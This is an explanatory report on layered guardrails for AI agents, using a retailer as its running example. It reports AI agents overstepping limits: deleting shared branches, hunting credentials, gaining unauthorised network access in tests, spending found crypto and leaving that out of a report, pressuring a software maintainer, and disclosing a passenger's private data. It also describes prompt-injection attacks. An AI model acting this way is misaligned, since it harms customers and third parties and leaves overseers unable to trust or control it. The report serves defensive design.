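# Layered guardrails for deployed AI agents: human review, brand safety controls and AI systems that check other AI systems

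## What the controls have to stop

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task by taking actions through software tools as well as by writing text. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies now let agents answer customers, pay out refunds, change software and buy advertising. Guardrails are controls outside the agent's model that limit, check or stop what the agent says or does. They range from a spending cap in ordinary software to a second AI model that examines each proposed action. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends using several guardrails at once because a single one is unlikely to provide enough protection. Each guardrail used this way is called a layer.

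### Agents and tool calls

OpenAI reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the language model controls how the work proceeds, which rules out simple chatbots. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes nearly the same distinction between workflows, which follow steps fixed in advance by code, and agents, in which the model chooses the steps. In an agent, the model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next step, until the task is finished or the loop hits a limit.

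An online retailer might use a support agent that answers questions, issues refunds and sends emails, taking 10,000 actions a day. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent's model cannot open the order database or move money by itself, so it produces a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the "look up order" tool and gives the order number. The retailer's software runs the lookup and returns the record. The model then makes two more tool calls, one to the refund tool with an amount and one to the email tool with an address and a text.

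Many of the controls act after the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, places checks there because software can still inspect the action before it affects anything outside the system.

Language models sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose, an error called hallucination. Osmani points out in *Lesson 10*, an engineer's tutorial, that in an agent this error may lead to a wrong action rather than just a wrong answer. A customer can doubt a wrong answer or check the website, but a refund issued by an agent is paid without human review unless the company has added that step. Some actions are also hard or impossible to undo. A retailer may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot unsend an email that contains another customer's address.

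Koch notes that an agent's steps may each look harmless but together produce an unacceptable result. For example, the retailer's policy may allow a £30 goodwill refund but not five of them on the same £100 order. A check that examines one call at a time will pass all five.

### Five kinds of failure

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that has an AI model approve or block actions in the user's place. The cases come from programming, but they apply fairly easily to a shop.

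The first is overeager help, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to clean up "old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on the local machine. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. This failure is hard to spot because the action looks like ordinary problem-solving. At the retailer, an agent might refund the kettle but also issue an unauthorised voucher and send the customer's home address to the manufacturer.

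A simulated refund claim shows how far an overzealous agent can go. According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, the testing company Vals AI told six assistants to recover a fare after the claim deadline had passed, and to try everything possible. Grok 4.7 generated 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office. Fable 5.1 read in a confidential email that the passenger's mother was ill and disclosed this to five organisations. Vals AI ran each model only once, and its instruction came close to inviting excess, so the test illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how common it is.

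The second cause is honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy. When a user at Anthropic wrote "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else. At the retailer, an agent could similarly confuse two customers called J. Patel. An agent that believes a customer's lie about a missing parcel fails in much the same way, since it follows its instructions faithfully but acts on false information.

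Prompt injection is different because an adversary supplies the instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes it as untrusted text that enters an AI system and attempts to override its instructions. This is possible because the agent's loop passes the company's rules, the customer's message and retrieved web pages to the model as text, and the model cannot always tell which text to obey. In a crude attack, the attacker tells the agent in a chat message to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000, an example from OpenAI's guide. In a subtler attack, the attacker plants the text where the agent will find it, perhaps in the comment field of a returns form, and the customer whose case the agent is handling is not involved.

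The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own. In March Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. By September, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because it showed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

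Two other cases are similarly hard to classify. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a research model that needed test currency for a programming task, searched for funded wallets using publicly known recovery phrases, and spent coins from one of them. The coins had no real-world value, but the model questioned whether it had permission to use them, rationalized doing so, and left their source out of its final report. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, to pressure him into reversing his rejection of its code.

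The break-ins, the wallet and the attack on the maintainer look more like a much worse form of overeager help than signs of a secret agenda, and all of them can be explained without one. A retailer should probably prepare for this kind of behaviour first. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

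"Overreach" is the general word for an action beyond what the user or the company authorised, whatever the agent's reason for it. The reason affects how to fix the problem. Clearer instructions may restrain an overeager agent and better data may prevent mistakes, but neither will deter an attacker. The reason matters much less at the moment of action because, Anthropic writes, the defence in all four cases is to block the action.

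The fifth and last kind of failure is an agent telling a customer something wrong or embarrassing, which it can do without a dangerous tool call. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares, as the law professor 박 recounts in *AI가 결제하는 시대, 소비자는 무엇을 통제할 수 있어야 하나*. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* also raises the possibility that a chatbot describes a policy correctly but applies it wrongly to a particular customer.

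Controls have to stop embarrassing replies as well as errors. When a customer of a Romanian bank told its AI assistant, Lia, that he was wasting his time with it, Lia called him an idiot and then passed him to a human colleague. Observator News' *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client "idiotule"* reports the bank's explanation that such agents in rare cases reproduce the language they encounter, even under rules meant to prevent it. A cap on refunds would not have stopped the insult, which only a control that checks the text of replies could have caught.

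### The layers, in the order an action meets them

Five layers recur in the designs that companies describe, though the names vary.

- Fixed rules, which ordinary software enforces, cover the tool and the details of a call, such as the amount and the recipient, and allow or refuse the call before it runs.
- Content filters examine text, either a message on its way to the agent or a reply on its way to the customer, and stop what falls into a forbidden category before it arrives.
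- A supervising model receives the proposed action, with as much of the conversation as its designers pass on, and allows or blocks the action before it runs.
- A human checkpoint puts the proposed action and some background in front of a person, and the agent waits until that person approves, changes or rejects it.
- An audit draws on stored records of whole conversations and their results, and a person or an auditor model carries it out after the actions have taken effect.

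Real systems don't always follow this order. A prompt injection filter, for instance, has to check incoming text before the model proposes anything. Not every action needs every layer, either. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating determines which calls pause for a further check and which go to a person, a step called escalation. At the retailer, an order lookup might only have to pass the fixed rules, a £15 refund might also need the supervising model's approval, and a £400 refund might have to wait for a member of staff.

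Koch offers a test for deciding which layer should handle a requirement. An automatic check before the action is suitable when software can observe the relevant facts in time, someone can state the rule precisely, and a mistake would be hard to undo. In his example of an agent that buys supplies, "Only approved vendors may receive orders" passes the test, while purchases above €5,000 go to a person. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" fails because fairness is too open-ended for a yes-or-no check, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. At the retailer, software can instantly compare a refund with the price paid, but only a review of hundreds of conversations will show whether the agent is less generous to customers who write poor English.

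Product names don't correspond exactly to these layers. A "guardian agent", a term the Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis uses in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, watches other agents with both AI-based and fixed checks, so one product may cover two or three layers. Buyers can learn more by asking what information a product receives and whether it acts before or after the tool call runs than by relying on its name.

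OpenAI's model spent the coins on June 26, and the company discovered it about three months later, on September 25, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before the break-ins the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It had mostly reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the evaluations had run. It has since added a classifier (an automatic sorting program) that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs.

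### Three places for a person

"Human oversight" can mean three different jobs. A person may approve each action before it happens (a "human in the loop"). A person may watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Or a person may review the finished work.

Programmers already switch between these jobs depending on the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He also left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other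 people. The vendor chose these examples, but the last one is directly relevant to a retailer whose agent writes to customers all day.

The three jobs differ in what they can prevent. An approver can stop any action that comes up for approval, but only while he or she is still paying attention. The role's persistent weakness is approval fatigue, where approvers take less care as requests pile up. A watcher can only cut a bad run short. The retailer's agent takes an action every nine seconds on average, so if a watcher needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will have taken about 13 more actions. A reviewer the next morning can issue refunds, apologise and correct the instructions, but can't recall emails the agent has already sent.

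### Misses and false alarms

Any check that sorts actions into harmful and harmless can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions are harmful. A check gives each action a suspicion score and blocks those that score above a threshold. The retailer sets the threshold, and a lower one makes the check stricter.

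| Setting | Harmful actions let through | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 100 | 3% | 990 of 9,900 | 10% |
| Middle | 10 of 100 | 10% | 297 of 9,900 | 3% |
| Lenient | 30 of 100 | 30% | 99 of 9,900 | 1% |

Moving the threshold for blocking an action lowers one of the two rates but raises the other, because harmful and harmless actions overlap. A large refund to a new bank account is sometimes fraud and sometimes a customer who has changed banks. A threshold low enough to stop every fraud of that kind will also stop the honest customer. The same tradeoff applies when several AI models vote on an action. If one vote is enough to block, few harmful actions get through but many harmless ones are stopped. Requiring a unanimous vote to block has the opposite effect. To lower both rates at once, the retailer needs a check that separates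 the two groups better, through a more capable model or more information about the case.

At the middle setting, the check blocks 90 harmful actions and 297 harmless ones, so more than three in four of its alarms are false, even though its false-alarm rate is only 3%. This happens because harmless actions are so much more common that 3% of them outnumber nearly all of the harmful ones. Whoever handles the alarms will therefore spend most of their time on customers who did nothing wrong.

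The right setting for each tool depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed £10 refund costs the retailer £10, but an email that discloses someone's medical history may do far more harm, so for that tool the retailer might reasonably accept the strict line and its 10% of false alarms.

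## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Ordinary software can enforce fixed rules without a suspicion score. For example, it can compare a refund with a cap and return the same answer whatever a customer has persuaded the agent to believe. But someone has to write the rules before the agent goes live, and they cover only the cases that person thought of.

### Writing the limits

The retailer begins by listing every tool the agent can call, including those that came with the software and that nobody plans to use. For each tool, it notes whether a call can spend money, send or publish something, delete something, or read private data, and whether the retailer could undo a mistake. It then assigns each tool one of three rules. "Allow" lets the call run without a person's approval. "Ask" holds the call until an employee decides. "Never" refuses the call, so staff who want it done have to do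 it themselves. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar category for sending code or secrets outside, which a user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

Few actions are fully reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for full reversibility: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A refund doesn't qualify because the retailer needs the customer or a bank to return the money, and a sent email doesn't qualify because someone outside has received it. A change of delivery address does qualify if the software saved the old address and the parcel hasn't left.

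*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by consequence and reversibility, from reading records to moving funds and creating further agents. Risk depends on the details of a call as well as the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), for example, puts a draft email in a lower risk tier than an email sent to an outside recipient. One tool may therefore need several rows, as in this table for the retailer's agent. The amounts are illustrative.

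| Call | Consequence | Can the retailer undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the current customer's order | Reads private data | Nothing to undo unless the agent passes it on | Allow |
| Export other customers' details | Reads private data | No, once they leave the company | Never |
| Draft an email | None until someone sends it | Yes | Allow |
| Email the address on the order | Sends | No | Allow up to 150 an hour in total, then ask |
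| Email any other address | Sends | No | Ask |
| Reply on a public review site | Publishes | No, once people have read it | Ask |
| Refund up to £50 | Spends | Only with outside help | Allow until the daily total reaches £3,000, then ask |
| Refund over £50 and up to £500 | Spends | Only with outside help | Ask |
| Refund over £500, or more than the customer paid | Spends | Only with outside help | Never |
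| Change a delivery address | May send goods astray | Yes, until dispatch | Ask |
| Delete a customer record | Deletes | Only if a backup exists | Never |

The daily total matters because the £50 cap limits only the size of each refund. An agent that spent all 10,000 of its daily actions on £50 refunds would pay out £500,000 without breaking the cap. With the daily total in place, it could pay out £3,000 before needing staff approval. An agent that buys advertising needs a similar total.

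How well a spending limit works also depends on how the software counts the money. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals and includes money that the agent has reserved but not yet spent. If the retailer's total reset at midnight, an agent could pay out £3,000 just before and another £3,000 just after. If the total ignored pending refunds, the agent could promise the last £50 of the limit in several conversations at once.

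The hourly email limit is meant to contain an agent stuck in a loop. It would not have stopped the train-fare assistant, which spread its messages over 15 simulated days. The rule on other addresses would have caught it, because each message to the MP's office would have waited for a member of staff to review it.

### How much to ask

The table allows some irreversible actions without review. A stricter sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sends every order, payment and deletion to review because none is reversible, and the book acknowledges that this creates review queues. Waghmare and Sufi's default is also strict, with software asking a person before any change the agent can't exactly undo.

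Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden on reviewers by replaying 1,209 harmless runs that other researchers had recorded with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A version of their policy would have paused 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, a retailer handling 2,000 conversations a day would have to review more than 3,100 requests daily. Reversibility alone is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask for approval. A wrong £10 refund, for example, is hard to recover but does little damage. Waghmare and Sufi also warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity.

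Sorting the actions also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classifications for 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. Toolmakers' own labels, such as "read-only", differed from the draft for 118 of the 481 tools that the researchers could compare. The retailer should check such labels before relying on them, and give any tool missing from its table the rule "never".

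Each rule also needs an owner. Koch proposes writing every control as seven items: who acts, what the action is, what it affects, under what condition, what the software decides, what record it leaves and who is accountable. For the £50 cap, the record might be a log entry showing the order and the decision, and the accountable person might be the head of customer service. Without these two items, nobody can later find out why a refund went through or who may change the cap.

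### Why instructions don't enforce a limit

The retailer could write "never refund more than £50" in the agent's instructions. Developers often write similar rules. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and classed 64% of the statements in them as policies.

A language model doesn't always follow instructions, such as a cap on refunds. It may make a planning error, or an attacker's text may lead it to exceed the cap. Even if the model complied 99.9% of the time, 1,000 requests for refunds above the cap would produce about one forbidden refund, and a determined customer can keep rephrasing the request. A cap in the payment software applies whether or not the model complies.

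*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the software outside the model permitted almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. On the hardest level, none of 879 did. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the checking software, says the hardest level had no permitted capabilities and a $0 limit, so legitimate transfers would presumably have failed too. The results show that persuading the model isn't enough when the software refuses every transfer, but they don't measure how well a usable policy would distinguish legitimate transfers from unauthorised ones.

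FORGE, a system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), enforces airline and retail rules outside the agent. It is a better test of limiting what an agent can do because the agent still has to complete customers' requests. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a related system, reports that FORGE raised the number of successful trials from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90, though on only six selected tasks.

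The refund cap also belongs in the agent's instructions, even though the software enforces it. The agent will then propose fewer refunds that the software refuses, and it can tell the customer early on that a colleague must decide.

### Enforcing the limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and access rights that its task requires. The retailer can leave the deletion tool off the agent's list and give the agent a login that reads only the current customer's orders. The agent then cannot delete a record, however a request is worded. Koch notes that least privilege also makes the other rules easier to enforce. One cap covers all refunds if the agent can pay them only through the refund tool, but the agent could bypass that cap if it also had a general login to the payment system.

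The remaining calls go through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and holds the passwords the agent lacks. Suppose the model proposes a £34 refund for the broken kettle. The proxy checks that the refund tool is on the agent's list, looks up the price paid, adds £34 to the day's refunds and compares the results with the limits. It then forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for staff.

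The proxy should look up the price itself, because the model may have got the figure in a tool call wrong or the customer may have lied about it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) builds on this principle by treating the model's output as a proposal and checking it against the actual state of the system. Their prototype, which manages cloud computers, stopped every unsafe proposal in their own benchmark and added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

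The retailer must also decide what happens when the proxy fails. Uchibeke's design refuses calls if the checking service is unavailable, and *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) sends an action for review if the check fails. Letting calls through instead would suspend every cap during the outage.

Overlapping rules can undo a limit even when the proxy works. In *AESP*, an action goes ahead if any active policy permits it, so the most permissive one applies. If the retailer's proxy worked this way, a temporary Christmas rule allowing £200 refunds would override the £50 cap without anyone changing it.

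Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what the software then does). Their opening example pauses a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a verified family member. The retailer's rule for larger refunds could take the same form:

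```
rule @inspect_larger_refund
trigger
    Refund
check
    amount_above_50
    !amount_above_500
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and a programmer writes a short function to test each condition. Every condition must hold, so this rule applies to refunds above £50 and up to £500. A separate rule ending in "stop" would block larger refunds. In *AgentSpec*, "user_inspection" prompts the user to confirm the action. The retailer would have to send that prompt to its staff, because the user in the chat is the customer requesting the refund.

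Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on an agent that controls a robot. Without rules, the agent carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 78.57% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules' conditions took about a millisecond. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, and a retailer won't have a complete list of future frauds.

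An agent that runs code needs a further limit. *ActPlane* points out that a script the agent wrote earlier can take actions that a check on tool calls doesn't detect. The company can therefore run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the agent can't reach other systems unless the company allows it. If the retailer's agent writes a script to analyse returns, the sandbox can hold a copy of the returns data and have no internet connection.

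A sandbox restricts which systems the agent can reach, but it doesn't apply business rules. In an example from Uchibeke, an agent with a $100 limit makes a $500 charge, which goes through because the sandbox permits the connection. Yang makes the same point about an agent that sends out a customer database over a permitted connection. Isolation also depends on correct configuration, as Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure about its misconfigured tests showed.

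### What a rule can't judge

Fixed rules can't check intent or whether the kettle was really broken. A customer who lies about a £40 kettle gets past every rule in the table, and so does an agent that misunderstands an honest customer.

Other company rules depend on what the customer says in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the examples of a customer explicitly confirming a booking, or answering yes or no to an offer of insurance. A check that receives only the tool's name and the amount cannot verify either. The company can add a confirmation button, which gives the software a definite fact to check, or use an AI model to read the conversation.

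Rules can also be too broad or too narrow. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules, one rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another protected only the sensitive files named in its examples and missed similar ones. The retailer would make the same mistakes if it blocked every refund to a new bank account, or blocked only the five addresses that fraudsters used last year.

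Translating a written policy into a formal rule is hard in general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The retailer should therefore test each rule on cases it ought to allow as well as cases it ought to block.

Even a correct refusal leaves the customer's problem unsolved. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, controls blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. That is a single study, and FORGE's much better result comes from six selected tasks, so neither predicts what the retailer will see. The retailer needs to count correctly resolved cases as well as blocked actions.

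### Permitted steps, forbidden results

The £50 cap doesn't stop repeated £30 goodwill refunds on one order, and Uchibeke acknowledges the same weakness in software that evaluates each transfer separately. Where money is concerned, the retailer can fix this by adding up all refunds on an order and sending the second goodwill payment to staff, as long as it knows in advance what to count.

Information is harder to track. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it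 would break the user's restriction.

Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval before any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks, while a rule that asked for approval before every change would have paused it in 18. The other 11 would have been paused only because the software treats a web request as a possible leak. But the auditor in the invoice example would probably be on the approved list, so the file would still go out.

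Hossain and colleagues instead track where the contents of each file came from. Whenever the agent creates a file, their monitor attaches the history of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied only part of a source. Before the file leaves, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction. It blocks the action if it finds a violation or the history is incomplete.

Researchers tested the monitor on two small language models, with 120 malicious runs for each. It reduced the number of runs in which the agents carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files.

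These results come from 24 scripted attack templates and assume that the monitor sees every relevant event. When the monitor saw only some events, blocking every uncertain case cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. Such tracking is probably worthwhile for the retailer where the agent both handles customer data and writes to outsiders, but a running total is enough for refunds.

### When users loosen the rules

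People who find the checks annoying often weaken them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Such a rule lets Claude Code run matching commands without asking the user for approval.

About 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules nearly equivalent to unlimited permission, because the agent can run any code it writes. It doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those who had created rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

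These figures, which Anthropic published in support of auto mode, show that a company can't assume its original limits are still in force. They don't measure how much harm the loosened rules caused, because they count settings rather than accidents. Auto mode partly addresses the problem by ignoring very broad allow-rules while it is on, but narrower ones still take effect before its AI check.

Customers can't edit the retailer's rules, but a manager facing a long queue might raise the refund cap from £50 to £500. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions. The retailer could require the rule's owner to approve such changes and put an expiry date on every temporary increase, so that a cap raised for the January sales doesn't remain in force in June.

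## Protecting the brand in conversations and advertising

A cap on the refunds the retailer's agent can pay doesn't limit what the agent can promise. If the agent writes "you'll have your £34 back by Friday" without calling the refund tool, the payment software has no payment to block. The customer has the promise in writing, and the company may have to pay for it, as Air Canada did. To catch that sentence, the retailer needs a brand safety control, a check that keeps an agent's statements, published content and ad placements within limits the company has set to protect its name.

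The term "brand safety" comes from advertising, where it means keeping a company's advertisements away from content that could harm its reputation. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, distinguish it from general content moderation, which looks for material that violates a platform's policies. Which content is unsafe for a brand depends on the advertiser. A children's cartoon violates no policy, but a whisky maker will want to keep its advertisements away from it, and in some cases the law requires this.

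The second meaning is keeping a company's own AI system from harming its reputation. The Romanian bank's assistant failed in this sense when it called a customer an idiot. The two problems call for different controls because a company can only decide whether to advertise beside other people's content, but it can check and change its own system's replies before customers read them.

### One message from question to reply

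Suppose the retailer gives refunds on unopened goods for 28 days and store credit for 60, and a customer writes: "I bought a kettle five weeks ago and never opened it. Can I still get a refund?" The order is 35 days old, so the right answer is store credit.

A topic filter first checks whether the customer's message is about something the agent handles, such as returns. If the message asks for something else, such as computer code or medical advice, the customer gets a fixed sentence about what the agent can help with.

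Software then retrieves the current returns policy and the customer's order, with its date and price, and adds both to the model's input. Without this step, the model would answer from patterns in its training data and might well describe a returns policy common among other shops. Retrieval helps only if the documents are up to date, so each one needs a date and an owner, and the software should leave out expired versions.

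The model now drafts a reply: "Yes, you have 60 days to return unopened items. We'll refund £34 to your card by Friday."

Next, a second AI model, or the same one with new instructions, splits the draft into separate claims and looks for support for each in the retrieved text. The 60-day figure appears in the policy but applies to store credit, so a check that only searched for the number would pass the draft. To catch the error, the check has to compare the whole claim, including what the customer receives, with the policy and the order date.

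Another check looks for promises, meaning any sentence that commits the company to a payment, price, deadline or exception, such as "We'll refund £34 to your card by Friday." Ordinary software can compare that sentence with the payment records, which show no refund, and with the policy, which doesn't include a Friday deadline. The retailer could also let the agent make commitments only in approved sentences, with the amount filled in from the payment system.

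In late 2023, according to Fast Company, a user told a California Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything the user said, and the chatbot then agreed to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. This check would have caught the error by comparing the offer with the price list, regardless of what the user had told the chatbot.

The same step can cover forbidden claims, such as "the safest kettle on the market" or a disparaging remark about a competitor. The retailer's legal and marketing staff have to list these claims, because a general-purpose model has no information about which ones the company can substantiate.

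The last check screens the reply's tone for insults, swearing, sarcasm and any suggestion that the agent is human. The false promise passes this check because it is polite, so a retailer that checked only tone would have sent it.

The software can now send the reply, return it for rewriting or hand the conversation to a person. Here it returns the draft with the reasons for the failure, and the model writes, "Your order is past our 28-day refund period, but you can still return the kettle for £34 in store credit if it's unopened." All the checks run again, because a rewrite can introduce a new mistake. If the second draft fails too, a member of staff takes over and sees the customer's question, both drafts and the reasons they failed. The conversation should also go to a person when the customer asks for one or the policy doesn't cover the case.

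The retailer must hold each reply until all of these checks are complete. Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model generates it, so the customer could read a promise before a check at the end can block it. Holding the reply makes the customer wait, so the speed of the checks is important.

### Keeping an agent to its job

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast check of this kind that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The check examines each message before the agent receives it and each final reply before the user sees it. The same AI model handles both and returns a single decision, allow or block.

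The model decides by comparing the text with a description of the agent's job. An allowlist describes, in plain language, the requests and replies that belong to the job, and a blocklist describes known attacks and forbidden behaviour. Another AI model drafts the allowlist from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The check then runs in "shadow mode", recording decisions without enforcing them, so that staff can find legitimate requests the draft left out. A person reviews every new version before it takes effect.

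The researchers tested several versions on 2,000 messages for four kinds of agent, covering office work, team chat, banking and travel. Most of the messages were synthetic. Some of the hardest were sensible requests sent to the wrong agent, such as asking the banking assistant to book a flight.

| What the checking model received | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
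| General description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Blocklist only | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| First allowlist | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Revised allowlist | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

The blocklist did badly because it describes attacks, and a request to the wrong agent isn't an attack. The researchers revised the allowlist by studying the first version's errors, which could have fitted it too closely to this test, but its accuracy was still about 96% on messages they hadn't used in the revision.

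Pal and colleagues consider the revised allowlist the best configuration. Adding a blocklist reduced misses from 47 to 20 but raised false alarms from 36 to 82. Their choice seems right for an agent that mostly answers questions about parcels, though the stricter combination may suit one that can move money.

Uber aims for at least 90% of calls to the checking model to finish within 100 milliseconds. This is feasible because the model writes only one word, and about 93% of its input is the same from one request to the next, so the servers can reuse most of the processing. In a test at 5 to 50 requests a second, 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds, not counting delays in the network or the rest of the application.

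The time limit also affected security. In one comparison, the model Uber chose let through 15% of the generic attacks and typically took 95 milliseconds. A slower model let through 7%, but it typically took 150 milliseconds and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the check blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These are the operator's own figures, and the paper gives them in one sentence, without a sample size, time period or outside confirmation. They are better than the benchmark results, perhaps because real traffic contains fewer deliberately difficult cases.

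The counting method also leaves some room for error. A stronger AI model classifies production messages without access to the check's decision, and people then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. An attack that both models miss is counted only if it falls in that sample. The system also rejects messages whose prompts are too long, as 2.1% of 23,738 production prompts were. It's unclear from the paper whether the false-block rate includes these rejections, though a customer with a long but honest complaint would experience one as a block.

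If the retailer's 2,000 daily conversations contained four customer messages each, even a 1% rate of wrongful refusals by the incoming check could block about 80 messages a day. Blocked customers therefore need a way to reach a person.

Requests that mix permitted and forbidden content also cause problems. In a separate test, the check blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a valid request with an out-of-scope or hostile one. Blocking the whole message is sensible if the second part is an attack, but a customer who asks where her parcel is and also asks for a joke would probably get neither, when the retailer would want to answer the first part and ignore the second.

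The researchers also had other AI models attack the check, giving each several attempts. The check stopped more than 90% of the attacks in most conditions, and more than 85% when the most capable attacker knew the exact allowlist. However, the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the first-turn attacks because of their own safety training, so a determined person might succeed more often.

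The evaluation covers only users who type directly to the agent. Pal and colleagues exclude instructions hidden in web pages or documents, malicious changes to the agent's tools, false information planted in its memory, and attacks spread over several messages. They also exclude unauthorised tool calls made between the incoming message and the final reply. For example, an agent could pay out money after a prompt injection and then write an acceptable reply.

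The paper's approach might also miss the false refund promise. A returns agent is supposed to write about refund periods, and the paper doesn't describe checking replies against a current policy or price list. The retailer would still need its source and promise checks, and the fixed rules on the payment.

### Faults inside and outside the model

In January 2024 a customer of DPD, a parcel delivery company, got its chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how terrible the company was. The bot also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, one post about the exchange received 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chat, which it said had worked successfully for several years.

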